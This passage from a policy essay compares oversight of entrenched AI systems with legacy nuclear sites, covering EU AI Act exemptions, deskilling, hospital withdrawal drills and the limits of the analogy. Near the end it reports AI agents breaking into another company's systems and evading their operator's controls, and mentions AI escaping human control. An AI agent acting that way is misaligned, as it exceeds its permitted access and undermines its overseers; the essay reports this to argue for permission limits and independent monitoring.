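A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements for it take effect is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that the exemption covers the whole type and model. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a triage system in November 2027, it can later sell identical copies to a thousand more hospitals without meeting the new requirements. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's outright bans apply to both old and new systems.

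Exempting existing users is sensible if the alternative is cutting them off, but new customers don't depend on the system yet. The rule lets dependence on an older design grow, and gives the supplier a reason to leave that design unchanged even when it could be made safer. British nuclear law is also more lenient towards old plants, but it never exempts them from practicable improvements.

The exemption may matter less in practice because AI suppliers often change their products, and a new underlying model could well count as a significant change. But a supplier of specialised hospital software might keep the same design for years.

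### Does switching AI off keep people skilled?

A fallback that relies on people works only if those people can still do the work. *The enrichment paradox* cites a study of 19 experienced doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. Without it, their detection rate for growths that can turn into cancer was 21% lower than before. In another study, 38% of airline pilots who had long relied on autopilot failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator, although pilots' hand-flying skills generally held up well.

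The paper builds these findings into a mathematical model. *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of work that people hand to AI. Capability changes over time as follows:

Change in *H* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning, at a speed set by α. People learn from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The second part is forgetting, which has its speed set by β and increases as they hand over more work. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

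In a simulated society with an AI whose capability was 0.9, human capability settled at 0.127 when the AI was always available. When the AI was unavailable 25% of the time, human capability settled at 0.346, about 2.7 times as high. In separate runs, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised human capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and it took a 40% requirement to raise it above 0.5.

These numbers come from a model, and nobody has observed a workplace where capability fell to 0.127 or rose to 0.346. The paper estimates the rate of forgetting in each profession from a single result, and a curve with one adjustable number can always be made to pass through one point. The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its rates of forgetting but not yet the tipping point. Under other assumptions, the benefit of outages ranged from 1.2 to 11 times. The model gives a reason to expect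 that practice protects skill, but a regulator shouldn't use it to set a quota.

Even if the figures were right, switching off a useful system a quarter of the time could do a lot of harm. In the invented hospitals from earlier, where working without AI causes three extra injuries a week, it would cause about 39 a year. Staff can get much of the same practice by judging a scan before they see the AI's answer.

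### A hospital group with one supplier

Suppose those hospitals are a group of five that together take 1,000 scans a day and are about to buy the triage system from a single supplier. The duties below adapt the nuclear and banking rules to their case. The thresholds are invented, and a regulator would need to adjust them with experience.

| Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|
| The first patient | The contract guarantees a year's notice of retirement. The group keeps its own records and a set of old scans for testing other models. |
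| AI sorts 10% of scans | Staff write a fallback procedure and begin regular practice without AI. |
| AI sorts 30% of scans | Every hospital passes a withdrawal drill and repeats it twice a year. A second supplier's model passes tests on the old scans. |
| AI sorts 60% of scans | The supplier provides a financial guarantee to cover the cost of moving to another system. Expansion stops if any hospital fails its drill. |
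| A new version, or a new power to act alone | One hospital repeats the tests and the drill before the others adopt the change. |

The second supplier's tests make the system *portable*, meaning the group can move to another model without starting again. The group can also use the last row to limit what the system can do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, and checking whether its failure could spread to other systems. For example, a triage model needs to put scans in order but not to cancel appointments.

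In a *withdrawal drill*, one hospital works for 24 hours without seeing the AI's results, and staff sort about 200 scans themselves. Managers measure how long urgent scans wait, how many of them staff miss, and whether the booking software still works without the AI's labels. They set the pass mark beforehand. For example, staff might have to read 95% of urgent scans within an hour.

During drills, the AI should keep running in the background, with a supervisor who steps in if staff overlook an urgent scan. Otherwise, the drills could hurt people. Losing the AI causes three extra injuries a week across five hospitals, or about 0.09 per hospital per day, so ten drills a year would cause nearly one serious injury.

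This kind of drill can't show what happens if the network goes down, or if the second supplier uses the same cloud company as the first. The group can test these cases separately by cutting the connection and working through old scans, which puts no patient at risk.

The yearly bill might look like this, with staff time at £100 an hour.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Ten drills at £10,000 each | £100,000 |
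| Sorting 100 scans a day without AI, at a minute each | £61,000 |
| A second supplier on standby | £300,000 |
| A 3% fee for a £1 million guarantee | £30,000 |
| Total | £491,000 |

In return, the group could replace a lost system in two weeks instead of 26. If the supplier suddenly failed, the faster replacement would prevent 72 serious injuries. With a 5% chance of failure each year, the package would prevent 3.6 injuries a year on average, at about £136,000 per injury prevented. With a 1% chance, that figure would rise to about £682,000. Nobody knows the probability, so the case for the full package is uncertain. The contract terms and the old scans cost very little and are worth having anyway.

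The standby supplier is the most expensive item. Several hospital groups could share one to save money, but if they all used the same main supplier, they would all need the standby on the day that supplier failed.

### Would these duties slow down useful AI?

Requiring preparations could delay the system's use, and delay also harms people. If the group had to spend eight weeks finishing all its preparations before using the system, the delay would cause 24 serious injuries. Even with a 5% yearly chance of losing the supplier, the duties would take nearly seven years to prevent that many. This is a strong reason to require only the least burdensome steps at first and add the others as dependence grows.

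Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment postponed the problem without solving it. By postponing every duty equally, legislators missed an opportunity to delay the most burdensome requirements while keeping a few simple ones, such as an exit plan, for systems that were spreading quickly.

A harder objection is that nobody can measure dependence precisely. The share of scans is easy to count but can mislead. An AI that sorts only the 5% of scans that staff find most difficult may be harder to replace than one that sorts half of the routine ones. A hospital could also keep the AI's share at 29% to avoid the drills. A register of contracts, like the one banks keep, would miss staff who use a chatbot on their own phones.

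The drill comes closer to measuring dependence, because it shows how well the hospital copes without the system. A regulator could use the share of scans to decide when drills begin, and let inspectors order one earlier if they suspect staff can no longer manage alone. Unplanned outages provide the same information at no extra cost, if somebody records how long the patients waited.

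## How far does the comparison between nuclear sites and AI hold?

Withdrawal drills and exit plans are unusual things to borrow from the nuclear industry, because most researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology are thinking of weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

### Bombs, reactors and old buildings

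Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for work in English. Hatz included works that engaged with a real nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, but left out those that argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The remaining works fell into four areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | A lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
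| Early development | The atomic bomb and the first plans for international control | Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead |
| International security | Deterrence and the Cold War arms race | Safety work can increase risk if it encourages faster deployment |
| International institutions | The International Atomic Energy Agency and arms treaties | Chips are easier to monitor than software |
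| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power and liability for accidents | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

Of the 43 works, Hatz discusses seven under domestic safety, but gives no totals for these areas. These seven draw on the regulation of nuclear power and of other industries such as aviation. The other three areas mostly concern weapons and attempts to control them. None of the works, as Hatz describes them, deals with waste, decommissioning or old civil sites.

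Hatz's search may have missed some work on old nuclear sites. The examples given of search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about waste or dismantling. But they also include "nuclear technology" and "nuclear governance", which should have found at least some work on old sites if much existed.

Other comparisons with civil nuclear power also focus on working plants. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system escaping human control and ask who should pay for the damage.

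Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can supply useful concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious policies easier to discuss, even if the two are not very similar. Critics often object that they are too different for the comparison to help, but even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but predicting that AI regulators will end up as constrained as ONR requires the two cases to be alike in the ways that matter.

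*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the more practical objection that the nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from rules for particular sectors. This is a reasonable worry about treaties modelled on weapons control. It applies less to lessons from old civil sites, which concern one regulator and one operator and lead to measures for particular users, such as hospitals.

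### The argument in premises

To argue from analogy is to infer that two things alike in known ways also share a further feature that one of them is known to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons. These similarities are real, but having a moon does little to explain why a planet has life.

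The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred. She also ruled out an analogy if a known difference removed an essential part of the cause. The encyclopedia considers the causal requirement too strict in general, since it would exclude analogies in mathematics, but it suits a prediction about what regulators will face. Applied to Sellafield, the argument runs as follows:

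1. Legacy facilities and entrenched AI systems share certain features. Stopping them at once would be harmful or useless, nobody can quickly replace them, and the operator knows far more than the regulator.
2. At Sellafield, those features caused weak leverage, slow clean-up, decisions based on poor evidence and a close relationship between regulator and operator.
3. No difference between the two cases removes those causes from AI.
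4. Regulators of entrenched AI systems are therefore likely to face similar outcomes.

Much of premise 1 follows from the definition of an entrenched system, so the argument does not cover the many AI systems that people could stop using right away.

Premise 2 is stronger for some outcomes than for others. ONR clearly lost its most powerful threat because it could not close the silos. But the clean-up also fell behind because of optimistic planning and staff shortages, which could happen at a site that ONR was free to close. Fines on Sellafield Ltd achieve little because the state owns the company, and that would be true even if another company could replace it.

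Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because AI differs from nuclear waste in at least six relevant ways.

### Switching off and switching supplier

The waste silos at Sellafield need constant care, whereas most AI services stop acting when the supplier switches them off. This makes the case for accepting a period of higher risk weaker for AI. Workers at Sellafield can make the waste safe only by doing something dangerous, but a hospital can usually retire a faulty model safely once it has another way to do the work.

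Sienicki and Sienicki point out that once people have acted on an AI system's outputs, stopping the system prevents further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) divides the remaining damage into six kinds: lost trust, unresolved responsibility, lost skills, distorted data, altered procedures and continuing harm to the people the system treated unfairly.

Frimpong's best example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, after the authority had stopped using the algorithm, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Officials also contributed to the harm by choosing to pursue the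 families, and the inquiry condemned the authority's conduct. Frimpong's other example, a biased hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker because, as Frimpong concedes, no independent evidence shows whether the tool affected the company's later hiring.

The lesson that applies more strongly to AI than to nuclear sites is to prepare a fallback. A tested fallback can make it possible again to switch off an AI system that society depends on, whereas no substitute could make it safe to abandon a silo.

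*One model can often replace another*, as the Pentagon found with Claude. It aimed to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August and had done so by early October 2026, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report of a BBC story. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week.

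A regulator with several suppliers to turn to needs a close relationship with any one of them less, and can refuse a supplier's requests more easily than ONR can refuse Sellafield Ltd's. The comparison still holds in that everything around the model is difficult to replace. One American official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features more than the models. The Pentagon's platform did not let staff build agents or give the AI access to their email. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a customer could switch to an equally good model and still lose much of the benefit.

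### Copies and speed

Sellafield's waste is on one site, and one company is responsible for it. But people can copy a model's weights, and once a developer has published them, no single licensee can answer for every copy. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that things without a physical form were far harder to govern. Nuclear-style international control might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, but genetic engineering may be a better guide for dangerous AI that many people can obtain.

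*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the nuclear comparison by pointing to the physical scale of training. By 2030, training one leading model could take 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Inspectors can look for operations on that scale while a company is building a model, but copies of a finished model are much harder to find because running one takes far less equipment than training it.

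Nuclear-style licensing could still work where the supplier keeps the weights private. For open-weight models, the case for setting conditions in advance is much stronger, because the supplier no longer controls every copy once it publishes the weights.

*AI changes in months*, so plans and reviews that run for decades are a poor guide to overseeing it. Reassessing a system whenever it changes matters more for AI than it does at Sellafield. But training staff and getting a replacement approved still take time.

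Somebody also has to decide how much risk is too much. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that political, legal and technical negotiation, not the technology itself, set the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology. Regulators would have to negotiate what level of risk is intolerable for AI in the same way, and might have to revisit it often. The comparison can also go out of date. Hatz warns that which part of nuclear history is most relevant may change faster than researchers can study it.

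### Private owners and disobedient agents

Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so fines have more force than they do at Sellafield. These companies also need insurance and credit. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk, not just on whether they meet minimum rules. The same institutions could put pressure on an AI supplier even when its regulator is weak.

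Courts can also expect more than an industry's usual practice. In a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues describe, the court held that a tugboat fell below the required standard of care because it had no working radio receiver, even though many other tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. The reasoning resembles Britain's ALARP test, and an AI supplier could not safely rely on the defence that its competitors had skipped the same precaution.

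The comparison still holds on the question of who pays when the operator cannot. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, even though the damage could be greater. An AI supplier might be losing money, or go bankrupt before repairing anything, so the case for setting funds aside early is stronger than for a state-owned company. Regulators should also take more care to avoid capture, because private owners can gain a great deal from lenient rules.

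Finally, *AI agents can act against their operator's wishes*. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing a task in a way OpenAI never intended. Nuclear waste can behave unexpectedly, but it cannot pursue a task. ONR assumes that a competent licensee controls its own equipment and understands it better than anyone else. A company whose agents evade its controls may not know what the agents are doing, so its assurances deserve less trust.

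Physical and technical barriers remain useful because they do not depend on the agent behaving well. Sienicki and Sienicki regard autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, including its tools, memory and supervision. A company can therefore reduce the danger by removing permissions, even if it cannot change the model's behaviour. Independent inspection becomes more important because, as Kierans and colleagues warn, companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. The problem is much smaller for a triage model that can only put scans in order.

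| Difference | Weaker lesson | Surviving lesson | Stronger lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI services stop when switched off | Accept more risk for a time to remove the hazard | Repair what the system leaves behind | Prepare and test a fallback |
| Another model can often take over | Work closely with the only operator | Plan to replace the surrounding software and skills | Keep the power to refuse |
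| People can copy the weights | Make one licensee responsible | License suppliers that keep their weights private | Set conditions before release |
| AI changes in months | Plan and review over decades | Allow time for training and approvals | Reassess after every major change |
| Most owners are private | Expect little from fines | Decide who pays if the operator cannot | Set money aside early and guard against capture |
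| Agents can disobey | Trust the operator to control the hazard | Use barriers that do not rely on good behaviour | Inspect and monitor independently |

Premise 3 therefore does not hold for clean-up that takes decades, except perhaps where people have lost skills or cannot trace every copy of a model. It holds best for weak leverage, but only until a substitute is ready.

### Is Chalk River a closer match than the silos?

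Most entrenched AI services resemble Canada's Chalk River reactor more than Sellafield's swarf silo. Even a perfect substitute for the silo would leave the old waste in place, whereas the Canadian regulator could probably have kept the reactor shut in December 2007 if another supply of medical isotopes had been available. A regulator could stop most entrenched AI services without creating a physical hazard, but patients or customers would suffer and politicians would come under pressure to intervene.

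Chalk River is therefore the better guide to a confrontation over a service that people need. It also unfolded over weeks, which is closer to the pace of AI than the decades at Sellafield. The silos there are more useful for understanding what an AI system leaves behind, such as insecure code.

Regulators would probably find it easier to suspend most AI systems than Chalk River suggests. Hospitals ran short of isotopes because other producers could not fill the gap quickly, whereas several companies sell similar AI models. The comparison is closer if every available model has the same fault, since changing supplier would not help. Sellafield's old laboratory, which still has no full replacement, poses the same problem over a longer period.

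### Is Sellafield too extreme to learn from?

Sellafield's ponds and silos attract attention because they are so hard to deal with, and choosing a case for its problems makes those problems look normal. Suppose a regulator oversees 200 old facilities and has weak leverage over ten of them. Someone who studied only those ten would find weak leverage every time, although it affected just 5% of the facilities.

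There is no good count of how often nuclear regulators get into this position, but some of ONR's other cases went better. For example, it refused to let the Heysham and Hartlepool reactors return to full power without measurements. The AI examples have a similar bias. Claude's removal from the Pentagon and the return of GPT-4o made the news because people objected, while many other models disappeared with little complaint.

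An extreme case can still show how a problem develops. It is also a hard test for a remedy. If working in small steps helps at a silo with unknown contents, it has a good chance of helping in easier cases. But fines and closure orders that achieve little at Sellafield may still work well on an ordinary AI supplier.

Hatz notes two further limits that researchers have raised: there is only one nuclear history to learn from, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy. People can partly get round this by testing some of the comparison's predictions directly on AI systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made." A hospital can likewise test a prediction by working for a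 day without its AI system.
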